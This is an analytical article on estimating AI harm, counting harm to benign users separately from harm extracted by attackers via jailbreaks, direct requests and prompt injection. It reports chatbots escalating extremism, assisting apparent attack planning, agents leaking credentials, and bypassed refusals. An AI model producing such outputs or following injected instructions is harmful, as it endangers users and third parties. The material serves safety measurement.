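# Counting harm to benign users separately from harm extracted by attackers

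## What the two counts measure and where the distinction comes from

Estimates of harm from AI systems usually begin with unsafe outputs, which are responses or actions that break a stated safety standard, whether or not they hurt anyone. Some unsafe outputs reach people who never sought them, and others go to people who worked to get them. An estimate can count the two kinds together or separately.

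Suppose a chatbot recommends mixing two household cleaning products that together give off a toxic gas. It gives this advice, word for word, to one user who asked how to clean a stained bath and to another who spent an evening trying to get a recipe for the gas. A log that stores only outputs would hold two identical entries, but the users differ in what they wanted and what they will do next. The first may follow the advice and collapse from the gas, while the second knows what the mixture does and may use it on somebody else or do nothing.

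Much safety testing has the same gap. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) point out in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* that standard benchmarks score each response in isolation. The results therefore show how often responses are harmful, but not what the user had asked for. Storing the prompt as well helps, but it doesn't establish who was asking. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, acknowledged in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) that it isn't always possible to infer a user's true intent from the prompt alone.

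The same output can be more harmful to one well-intentioned user than to another. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected advice on health and personal finance from three leading chatbots and had a language model rate its safety from 1 to 7, first without any information about the user and then with a profile of a particular person. Identical answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the profile described someone highly vulnerable, such as a person with little money, poor health and nobody to turn to. The researchers did not check the ratings against human experts, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

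### Terms

A benign user is someone who is neither seeking a harmful output nor trying to harm anyone. An attacker deliberately seeks a harmful output or action from an AI system, with or without a special technique, so someone who simply asks a chatbot for a scam letter is an attacker. Benign-user harm follows from unsafe outputs to people who did not seek them. Extracted harm follows from outputs or actions that an attacker obtained. Some people don't fit clearly into either group, such as a person in distress who asks for information to hurt himself.

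In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gives a model an input designed to make it produce what its safeguards should block. Prompt injection is an attack on the user by a third party, who hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the system acts against the user.

### Two simple estimates

In its simplest form, each estimate is a product:

Benign-user harm = conversations × chance of an unsafe output × chance that it leads to harm × severity

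Extracted harm = attackers × chance of success for their effort × chance that they act on it × severity × share due to the AI

In the first formula, "conversations" is the number of conversations benign users have with the system over a stated period, such as a year. The chance of an unsafe output is a base rate, meaning how common something is in a stated population (here, unsafe outputs per million conversations). Many unsafe outputs cause no harm because the reader notices the mistake or never acts on it, so the formula needs the third factor. Severity is how bad the resulting harm is, and it needs a unit such as money lost or people injured.

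In the second formula, "attackers" means the number of people who try over the same period. Their chance of success corresponds to the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that obtain the harmful output, for a stated set of attacks and number of tries. The rate has to be reported with a level of effort, since a person who tries a hundred times will usually do better than a person who tries once. The formula includes the chance that attackers act on the output because some are only curious or want to boast, and do no damage with it. Severity has the same meaning as before, though the victim is now often someone other than the user. The share due to the AI excludes harm that the attacker would have done anyway. It depends on uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the AI system than with the other means available.

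Some invented numbers show how far a count of outputs can stray from a count of harms.

| | Benign users | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 10,000,000 conversations | 1,000 people |
| Unsafe outputs | 100 (1 in 100,000) | 200 (1 in 5) |
| Harmful events | 2 (1 in 50) | 2 (1 in 100) |
| Events due to the AI | 2 (all) | 0.5 (a quarter) |

A log of outputs would show 300 failures, two thirds of them extracted, regardless of how severe the resulting harm was. Although most of the failures were extracted, benign-user harm would be four times as large as extracted harm if every harmful event were equally severe. If the attackers' events were a hundred times as severe, extracted harm would be twenty-five times as large.

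The attackers' side has had the more careful modelling. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, consider novices who attempt some large-scale harm. Let a be the expected number of attempts in a year, D the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of the time t that people put into an attempt, and p(t) the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds. The annual risk is then

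R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is R for a world with the assistant and its safeguards, minus R for a world without the assistant. In the model, safeguards add time. A novice who sends Q requests a day to an unprotected assistant has r answers after r/Q days. With safeguards, the same novice must also spend E(r) days evading them to reach the same chance of success, and some people will give up first.

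The share due to the AI is the uplift divided by the risk with the assistant. If 8% of attempts succeed with the assistant and 5% would have succeeded without it, the share is three eighths. The model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so it does not count the effect of more people trying because of the assistant.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, drop that assumption. For each of nine kinds of cyberattack, they estimate the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They multiply these estimates and compare the product with a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. No single factor dominated the increase, and all four contributed across the scenarios. The estimates came from experts and from language models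 standing in for experts, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with a single "share due to the AI", which may combine more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and more damage per success.

The benign-user formula has no such share, which is a simplification. A person who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot might have found equally bad advice through a search engine. Strictly, the formula should use how much the output raises the chance of harm, compared with whatever the person would otherwise have read.

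Both formulas also multiply averages, which gives the right answer only if the factors vary independently. The ratings Kempermann and colleagues collected suggest they do not, because an answer that is harmless to most readers can be dangerous to a few. If those few also ask the riskiest questions, the product of the averages will be too low. It is safer to estimate the harm for each group of users and add up the results.

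Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a guide to planning for failures, raises a broader objection. It argues that multiplying impact by likelihood does not work for systems at massive scale, because a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day, so its low likelihood gives false comfort. The formulas partly address this objection because they include the number of conversations. But multiplying a very severe harm by a small, uncertain probability can still make the harm look negligible.

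### From kinds of failure to kinds of user

Specialists in computer risk were already separating accidents from abuse in the 1990s. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) reproduces a list of problem sources that Neumann published in 1994, with separate entries for "inadvertent mistakes" in using a system and "wilful system misuse".

Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard set out an influential version of the distinction for machine learning in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019). They noted that more than 200 papers on adversarial attacks had appeared in two years, and that existing taxonomies covered either attacks or accidents, so they put both in one document. They define an intentional failure as one that an active adversary causes by trying to subvert the system, whether to make it misclassify something, to infer private training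 data or to steal the underlying algorithm. An unintentional failure occurs when a system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". They list eleven kinds of intentional failure and six unintentional ones. One of the six is incomplete testing, and their example, taken from earlier work, is a stop sign that the wind has knocked down, which is a more realistic danger for a self-driving car than an attacker who tampers with what the model sees.

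This split between intentional and unintentional failures is a precursor to the distinction between benign users and attackers, but the two differ. Siva Kumar and colleagues sorted failures by cause, and most of their unintentional failures concern how engineers train and test a system. In reward hacking, for example, a system exploits a gap between the reward its designers specified and the result they wanted, which can happen without a user. Their definition of an intentional failure also doesn't cover obtaining dangerous or forbidden content, the typical goal of someone who attacks a chatbot.

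When Microsoft started using the taxonomy, its engineers began to prepare a threat model for each machine-learning system before deployment. A threat model states who or what could cause harm, by what route, with what resources, and to whom. The taxonomy includes accidents as well as malicious behaviour, but Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) covered only malicious behaviour in the company's companion guide for ranking reported faults.

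Testers began to consider ordinary users when chatbots arrived. In 2023 Microsoft described how its AI Red Team, which probes the company's systems for failures, had tested the new Bing search engine. The team looked for ways an adversary could subvert the system, as a traditional security team would, and also for harmful content the system could generate for regular users.

In 2025 the same team reported what it had learned from testing 100 generative AI products. It described each test by the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness that made the failure possible, and the impact. The actor could be adversarial, such as a scammer, or benign, such as a typical chatbot user. The team wrote that the benign case is "probably worse" even when the content is the same, but that most AI safety research assumes adversarial intent.

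### Whether the benign case is worse

In the team's judgement, an unsafe output usually causes more expected harm when it reaches a benign user than when an attacker obtains it. The team did not measure this, but its formulas make the claim precise enough to be right or wrong. For a benign user, the expected harm is the chance that the output leads to harm times the severity. For an attacker, it is the chance that the attacker acts on the output, times the severity of the act, times the share due to the AI.

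Some content plausibly does less harm when an attacker extracts it than when a benign user receives it. An attacker who coaxes a chatbot into abuse reads what he asked for, and usually no further harm follows. The same abuse could distress someone who had asked for help with homework. Companies' rules for handling reported faults partly follow this reasoning. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) puts a manipulated response that only the attacker sees out of scope as a security vulnerability, and severity rises if the response reaches other users or affects decisions about them. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) gave a similar reason for excluding jailbreaks from Google's rewards for outside researchers: a jailbreak typically affects the user's own session, which makes its impact on users hard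 to assess.

For other content the claim looks wrong. A working procedure for a weapon would do little harm to an ordinary reader, who has no use for it, but an attacker who could not have found it elsewhere might use it to kill people. The cleaning products fall somewhere between, and which case is worse depends on how many readers follow the advice and how many attackers already knew the recipe. So the claim cannot hold for every kind of content, and whether it holds on average depends on the mix of content that a product lets through. Even where each output does more harm to benign users, the total harm to them can still be smaller if few such outputs reach them.

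Microsoft does not include the judgement in its own scoring. In its current classification, it attributes harmful content to "system malfunctions or malicious use" and decides only whether a report is in scope, without rating severity for either cause.

The team's remark about research priorities is easier to support, although ordinary users do appear in standard safety tests. The measures that Hu and colleagues list include attack success rates on adversarial prompts and false refusal rates on benign ones. The second measures over-refusal, or how often the system refuses or weakens help for a legitimate request, but not how often it harms the benign user. The MLCommons benchmark also moved away from ordinary users. Its 2024 version had three personas, which were a "typical adult user", a malicious user and a user at risk of self-harm. The first full release, which *AILuminate* (2025) describes,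 had only two, both "malicious or vulnerable users".

A developer with both estimates in the same unit could publish their sum as one figure for expected harm, or publish benign-user harm and extracted harm separately. The case for separate figures depends on whether the factors differ enough between the two groups that a sum would mislead the people who act on it. It also depends on whether anyone can sort real conversations into the two groups reliably enough for separate figures to be useful.

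## Deciding which count a harm belongs to

A human reviewer or automated classifier cannot see what a user wanted, so they have to infer whether the user is an attacker. They rely on what the user typed, sometimes on the account's other activity, and occasionally on what happened afterwards. Each kind of evidence can mislead them.

### The evidence for intent

The user's wording is the easiest evidence to obtain, because every log contains it. But it often doesn't reveal intent, since attackers and their victims ask about the same subjects. *HRGuard* (2026), a study of manipulation in relationships, uses 1,000 dialogues that cover both sides. Users on the attacker's side work towards message sequences, timing and concealment, while those on the victim's side ask the AI system to interpret repeated pressure or help document it. A filter that checks only the subject would treat the two alike.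 The opening message may not distinguish them either, because it only establishes the relationship.

The revealing words may also appear in a different message from the dangerous request. Euronews (2026) described a test in which a user asked the chatbot DeepSeek for examples of recent political assassinations and a politician's office address, and later asked about choosing a rifle. DeepSeek ended its answer by wishing the user happy and safe shooting. The rifle question alone could have come from a hunter.

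Some developers train classifiers to infer the user's goal from the prompt. The classifiers in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) summarise that goal and give a verdict of harmful or safe. A judge model then compares the summary with one written by a person, and checks for harmful requests presented as benign and benign requests flagged as harmful. But human annotators also infer the goal from the prompt, so a classifier can agree with them and still be wrong about the user.

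Signs of a bypass attempt are weaker evidence of an attack than they seem. An ordinary user has little reason to disguise a request, but one who has met a mistaken refusal behaves much like an attacker. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, simulate benign users whose first request looks unsafe. These users push back, rephrase, explain their legitimate purpose or approach the subject from another angle, and an attacker could type the same messages. If a company treats every retry after a refusal as an attack, over-refusal will inflate its count of attackers.

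Account history can connect requests that look harmless on their own. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts used to ask ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social media platforms and to polish internal work reports that revealed how the operation protected itself. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, recounts a Finnish case in which a 16-year-old spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before he stabbed three classmates. But an account history covers only one company's records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and sometimes moves between AI models.

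A person's later actions are the best evidence and the hardest to get. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says the company began investigating a scam operation in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another investigation, in which the company found online activity consistent with tactics a user had described to ChatGPT. Sometimes the evidence comes too late. The journalist Byron Kaye reports that OpenAI had banned the person who later carried out a school shooting in Canada in February 2026, but had not informed the authorities.

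A later act of violence can also reveal that a user the company took for harmless was an attacker. The company has almost no way to discover the opposite mistake, because the evidence that a supposed attacker was harmless would be that nothing happened.

### Three questions and the cases they sort

A reviewer can still ask the same three questions of every case. The table applies them to an ordinary failure and five harder cases.

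| Case | Did the user want the harmful result? | Did anyone use a technique to get past safeguards? | Who suffered the harm? | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user follows bad advice | No | No | The user | Benign-user harm |
| Malicious person simply asks | Yes | No | Usually someone else | Extracted harm |
| Curious tester | Wanted the output, not the harm | Often | Usually nobody | Neither, unless someone uses the output |
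| Distressed person gets round a safeguard | Perhaps, at that moment | Yes | The user | Extracted harm, on a line of its own |
| User with a grievance changes purpose | Not at first | Usually not | The user or others | Depends on who introduced the harmful purpose |
| Outsider attacks through a benign user's AI | No, but the outsider did | Yes, the outsider | Usually the user | Extracted harm, on a line of its own |

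A user's technique cannot decide which count a harm belongs to, because a malicious person can simply ask for harmful help. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to questions about terrorist misuse. Each test was one question and one answer, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal. A company that counted attacks by looking for bypass attempts would miss every malicious user who asked directly.

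In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reported that a US government watchdog had obtained information for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots, despite initial refusals. The watchdog's staff deliberately sought harmful outputs, so they count as attackers. Their successes belong in an attack success rate, but not in an estimate of extracted harm, because nobody acted on the outputs. Private individuals who test a chatbot out of curiosity should be counted the same way, though a company has less reason to believe them when they say they were only testing.

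A distressed person who works around a safeguard to get information about self-harm is harder to classify. By the definitions, this person has deliberately sought a harmful output, so the resulting injury is extracted harm. But in the rest of that count, the attacker and the victim are different people. Counting the injury as benign-user harm would also mislead, because readers would assume the person had asked an innocent question. Reporting such cases on a separate line avoids both problems, though it does not settle whether the user "misused" the chatbot, which some lawsuits depend on.

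Many distressed people would never appear on that line, because they don't bypass any safeguards or say that they are in distress. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on tests by the company Mpathic, which included 300 role-played conversations about suicide designed by 50 clinicians. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious cases. They also missed subtle cues in conversations about eating disorders, where the tests included cues framed as dieting, discipline or fitness. In a log, such a conversation would look like a user asking an ordinary question.

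### When the purpose changes

A user may start a conversation with a complaint and end it with a plan to harm people. The Christchurch Call Foundation built its Elevate benchmark to test conversations that could develop this way. The foundation supports commitments that governments and technology companies made after the 2019 attack on two New Zealand mosques. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), Mackenzie Rice, an adviser at the foundation, said that much of the earlier work had focused on the practical help a model might give an attacker. Her team wanted to know how chatbots affect people whose motivation to cause harm is still developing.

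Elevate covers 11 chatbots and has two kinds of scenario. When the simulated user seeks information, Elevate tests whether the chatbot notices a risk that should lead it to refuse or to withhold part of the answer. When the user expresses a grievance, it tests whether the chatbot avoids pushing that user towards a more extreme position. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice explain the method, which they were still developing. They write opening messages from open-source research on extremism, have an expert panel check them, and let a simulated user talk with the chatbot. Judges then score the whole conversation.

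A chatbot fails a scenario if a majority of the judges fail it. Rice said the team did not require unanimity because, at this early stage, people disagree about where harm begins. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a company that based its count on such verdicts would record a bare majority and a unanimous vote as the same failure, so it should also publish how the votes split.

The two kinds of scenario suggest dividing these conversations between the counts according to who introduced the harmful purpose. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) assesses chatbots in conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* recounts one of them, in which the user had spent several exchanges on fears about crime by migrants. The chatbot, Gab.ai's Arya, replied "Arm your household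 now", recommended guns and suggested an all-white patrol group. Because the chatbot introduced this plan to a user who had not sought unsafe output, any resulting violence belongs in benign-user harm, even if the victims are other people.

If the user introduces the plan, the harm counts as extracted from that message onwards. Conversations are harder to classify when each side goes a little further than the other. ISD points out that many chatbots flatter their users and imitate human connection, which can increase trust in what they say. A reviewer may be unable to tell whether such a chatbot changed the user's mind or only agreed with what the user already thought, in which case "unclear" is a more accurate label than either count.

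### When the attacker is somebody else

Prompt injection fits the definitions of both benign-user harm and extracted harm, so a company that applied both would count the harm twice. The calculation also combines factors from the two formulas:

Injection harm = benign users' tasks × share that contain hidden instructions × chance that the AI follows them × chance that this leads to harm × severity

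This harm would be zero without attackers, but it can grow with ordinary use even if the number of attackers stays the same, since one poisoned web page can affect every AI system that reads it.

In *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) tested agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools) on tasks that differ in who, if anyone, is malicious. They gave seven models the same environment, with a working browser, file system, command line and messaging tool. They wrote 80 tasks by hand and used GPT-4o to expand them to 356. Some tasks involve only a benign user, and the agent can do harm through carelessness, for example by pasting a secret key into shared code. Others add a colleague or customer with a malicious goal, played by a language model. In the rest, the user is malicious.

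The models behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of tasks when a benign user was the only person involved, and in 44.9% to 69.2% when there was also a malicious third party. When the user was malicious, the rate was 30% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 80.7% for o3-mini. These are not base rates, because the researchers designed the tasks to offer a chance of unsafe behaviour and excluded runs in which the agent failed before reaching it. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

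Comparing the rates for a single model is more useful. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 85.7% of the tasks with only a benign user and in 30% of those with a malicious user. When a third party was malicious, the rate was more than 60%. A single attack rate would average the results for malicious users and malicious third parties, which reflect quite different weaknesses, and it would change with the mix of tasks even if the model stayed the same.

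These tasks closely resemble prompt injection, but the third parties message the agent openly instead of hiding their instructions. *ActBench* (2026) gives another reason to report attack figures separately for each product. It uses 300 pairs of benign and malicious cases to check whether an agent stays within the permissions a benign task requires. Attacks on the same model succeeded between 73.7% and 94.4% of the time, depending on the agent software around it.

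The objection to adding a third count is that more may follow. *RiOSWorld* (2025) separates risks that originate with the user from risks in the environment, such as phishing emails and pop-ups. *ATBench* (2026) lists four sources of risk: user inputs, the environment, external tools and the agent's own decisions. If every route had a separate count, the counts would soon become too small to be useful.

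Asking who wanted the harm is enough to decide which count it belongs to, and the answer can be nobody, the user or an outsider. A poisoned web page and a sabotaged tool both involve an outsider. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a benchmark in which every user instruction is benign, includes tasks where the agent forwards a document containing confidential credentials to someone outside the organisation. This counts as benign-user harm if nobody tricked the agent into forwarding the document.

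Reports should count prompt injection separately wherever an AI system reads outside material. A report with only two totals should count it as extracted harm, because an attacker got the system to act. Applying this rule still takes judgement. Vijayvargiya and colleagues classify one task as benign with no third party, although the user asks the agent to run a calendar script that contains malicious code for deleting files. A reviewer who asked where the script came from might have classified the task as an attack.

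### Whether models can tell intents apart

A company with millions of conversations has to leave most of the sorting to models. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond when the task stays fixed and only the apparent intent changes. Each of its 115 prompt sets contains a benign version, a malicious version and a dual-use version that could plausibly be either. Each set also includes four paraphrases of the dual-use version, for a total of 805 prompts. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. Four human annotators accepted the intent of all the benign and malicious prompts and of 97.8% of the dual-use ones.

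The researchers tested 20 models and reported two measures of safety. Mean Safety is the share of all responses that are safe. Triplet Safety is the share of prompt sets in which the responses to the benign, dual-use and malicious versions are all safe. A model could fail only on the dual-use version in every set, which would give it a Mean Safety of 67% and a Triplet Safety of zero. Another could fail on all three versions in a third of the sets and score 67% on both measures. Among the tested models, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar Mean Safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher Triplet Safety.

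A model could get a perfect score on both measures by refusing everything, without understanding intent. The researchers therefore also scored helpfulness from 0 to 1 and gave unsafe responses zero. The average across models was 0.42, and the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.56. Malicious prompts lower these averages because they leave little room for safe help, but the average for dual-use prompts alone was still only 0.48.

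The paraphrase results are the clearest reason for caution about sorting conversations by their wording. On average, models answered all five wordings of a dual-use request safely in 53% of sets and all five unsafely in 21%. In another 25%, they answered some wordings safely and others unsafely, although the meaning was the same. A classifier equally sensitive to wording would put the same request in different counts.

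A model may be better at labelling a request than at answering it safely, so an unsafe answer does not prove that the model missed the risk. For each unsafe answer to a dual-use prompt, Uppaal and colleagues showed the model the prompt again, without its earlier answer, and asked whether it called for an unrestricted answer, a limited one or a refusal. Some models mostly chose the unrestricted answer, so they had not recognised the danger. GPT-5.4, whose training judges outputs instead of intent, more often chose a limit that its earlier answer had broken.

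The test is also easier than real sorting in one respect, because its malicious prompts reveal their purpose. A real attacker can type the benign version, and then the text contains nothing for a model to detect. The scoring may also be too generous. In a check on one model's responses, the automated grader rated the harm in dual-use answers 0.71 points lower than people did on a 0-to-3 scale, so the true share of sets with only safe answers could be below 53%.

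### What labelling errors do to the counts

Even a fairly accurate classifier can badly distort the smaller count. Suppose a company logs 1,000 unsafe outputs, 900 to benign users and 100 to attackers. Its classifier mislabels 20% of the benign users' outputs as attacks and 10% of the attackers' outputs as benign.

| | Labelled benign | Labelled attack | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign users | 720 | 180 | 900 |
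| Attackers | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Reported total | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

The company would report 270 outputs to attackers, nearly three times the true number, and two thirds of them would have gone to benign users. Its count for benign users would fall by only 19%. The attacker count is distorted more because benign users receive far more of the outputs, so mislabeling even a modest share of theirs adds a lot to the attackers' small total. For the two errors to cancel out, the classifier could mislabel only 10 of the benign users' 900 outputs, or about 1.1%.

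If the company then multiplied the 270 outputs by the attackers' chance of acting and the severity of what they do, it would overstate extracted harm by a factor of 2.7.

A company that knows its error rates can correct the count. Let N be the number of unsafe outputs, L the number labelled as attacks, f the share of benign users' outputs mislabelled as attacks, and m the share of attackers' outputs mislabelled as benign. The true number of outputs to attackers is

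A = (L − fN) / (1 − f − m)

With the numbers above, this is (270 − 200) / 0.7, or 100. But the answer depends heavily on f. The company would get 160 if it believed f was 15%, and 31 if it believed f was 25%.

To measure f directly, the company would need a sample of users whose intent it already knew. In practice it would probably rely on human reviewers, who also infer intent but may catch what an automated judge misses. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found a large gap between human and automated judgments on a related question, whether an agent had behaved unsafely. In a sample of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 judged 35.9% unsafe, compared with 71.7% for human experts. A company that publishes separate counts should therefore include its estimated error rates and show how much the counts change when those rates shift by a few percentage points.

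## How often ordinary users receive unsafe outputs

Benign-user harm depends on how often an AI system gives ordinary people an unsafe output. The companies that run these systems can measure this best because they hold the records of real conversations. A company draws a random sample of its traffic, has a language model label each conversation, and checks some of the labels against human judgements. It then divides the number of unsafe outputs by the number of messages, conversations or users in the sample.

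### What can distort the rate

Samples of user conversations rarely cover everyone. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts and conversations with file attachments. If people choose temporary chats for sensitive subjects, such a sample will contain too few of the conversations most likely to produce unsafe outputs.

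Because unsafe outputs are rare, labelling errors can inflate their measured rate, just as they can inflate a small count of attackers. Suppose 100 messages in a million are unsafe, and a classifier catches 90 of them but also flags one in every thousand safe messages. It will flag about 1,090 messages, of which only 90 are unsafe, and the company will report about eleven times the true rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can produce more false alarms than correct diagnoses.

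The denominator can greatly change the figure. If one reply in 100,000 is unsafe and each user receives 100 replies a week, up to one user in 1,000 receives an unsafe reply that week. The share is lower if the failures are concentrated among a few users. A rate therefore can't be interpreted without its denominator, and a rate per user also needs a time period.

### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

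In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the study that comes closest to giving a rate of harm to benign users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values.

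A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where the problem was very unlikely to arise, such as purely technical work. It also removed conversations where users showed malicious intent, so the remaining failures mostly involve non-attackers. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the problem in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

When the researchers compared the ratings with human labels, more than 95% were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it accepts a "severe" rating where a person would have chosen "moderate". Moderate cases are much more common than severe ones, so misrating a small share of them as severe would noticeably inflate the severe rate. The first model also discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

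The table combines the rates in the paper with those in Anthropic's summary of it.

| Form | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Only the first row, for distorted beliefs, is close to a rate of unsafe outputs, because a severe rating there describes something the AI did, such as confirming a delusion or inventing information. For the other two forms, a severe rating mostly describes the user, who relies on the AI for moral judgements or leaves decisions to it in many areas of life. An AI system could take part in such a conversation without any single reply breaking a safety standard, so adding the three severe rates together would not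 give a better estimate than the 1 in 1,300.

The researchers measured the potential for disempowerment because a transcript seldom shows what a person valued or did afterwards. They give the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and knows far more about the illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but actual disempowerment depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interests.

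To find cases where distortion did happen, they looked for signs such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. Dividing the last column by the two before it gives a rough estimate of how often potential distortion became actual distortion, about one in ten for beliefs and one in fifty for actions. The true shares could be higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so, or lower, since Anthropic treats the signs as reasonable evidence but not as confirmation.

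The rates were much higher in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness. The share was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. These percentages include moderate cases, so they are not comparable with the 1 in 1,300. The equivalent figure for all topics is at most about 2%, so the rate for relationships and lifestyle is at least four times the average. A product used mainly for companionship would probably have a higher rate than a general assistant, even if both used the same model.

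User feedback is a poor substitute for this kind of measurement. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so a company that relied on complaints would miss many of these cases. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the same feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or what users chose to rate had changed.

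### People at risk and unsafe replies

In October 2025, OpenAI published widely quoted estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health emergency or of unusually strong attachment to the chatbot.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% |

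The categories overlap, so the rows cannot be added together. In the first row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

These figures are counts of people at risk, regardless of whether ChatGPT's reply was good or bad. The 0.15% includes someone who wrote about suicide and received a kind answer with a crisis line number. To calculate a rate of unsafe outputs from this figure, a company would also need to know how often ChatGPT fails in such conversations.

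OpenAI did publish a failure rate, but for a different set of conversations. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91% of the time. Multiplying the remaining 9% by the 0.15% gives an unreliable estimate that about one weekly user in 7,400 receives a bad reply. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations is probably lower, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate may also be too low because it treats a user's whole week as one test conversation, although a person who writes fifty messages about suicide could receive a bad reply to any of them.

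The company also estimated that the update had reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm in real traffic by 65%. This is a relative change, so it could mean that the failure rate fell from 20% to 7% or from 0.2% to 0.07%. What counts as unsatisfactory is also somewhat uncertain, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

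### Rates from production traffic

In 2026 OpenAI began publishing estimates of how often its models' replies break its rules in ordinary use. The estimates appear in system cards, the safety reports that companies issue with new models. They come from deployment simulation, in which researchers take recent conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checks that reply. After the release, the researchers can run the same grader on the new model's real replies to see how accurate the estimate was.

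OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with the company's harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) estimated 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for OpenAI's new flagship model. OpenAI substantially changed the simulation behind these estimates between the two cards, so the lower figure is not evidence of a fivefold improvement. The July card also forecast that 0.07% of turns would contain disallowed sexual content and 0.02% would contain disallowed responses on mental health.

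The mental health figure is a rate of unsafe outputs, unlike the 2025 figures on users in distress. The figures still cannot be combined to find how often ChatGPT fails people in distress, because the grader looked for disallowed replies, while the 2025 estimates of improvement covered any reply that fell short of what OpenAI wanted.

The forecasts are for the model alone, so they include some outputs that other safeguards would block before the user saw them. They also mix benign users with attackers, because OpenAI sampled uniformly from all eligible conversations. Let u be the overall rate, s the share of turns that come from attackers, and g the share of unsafe outputs that go to attackers. The rate for benign users is then

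b = u × (1 − g) / (1 − s)

Suppose attackers account for 1% of turns. The benign rate would be 8.7 per 100,000 if none of the harassment went to them, and 2.2 if three quarters of it did. The published rate is therefore close to the maximum possible benign rate, as long as attackers are a small share of users. For sexual content, which people often request deliberately, the actual benign rate is probably well below the published rate.

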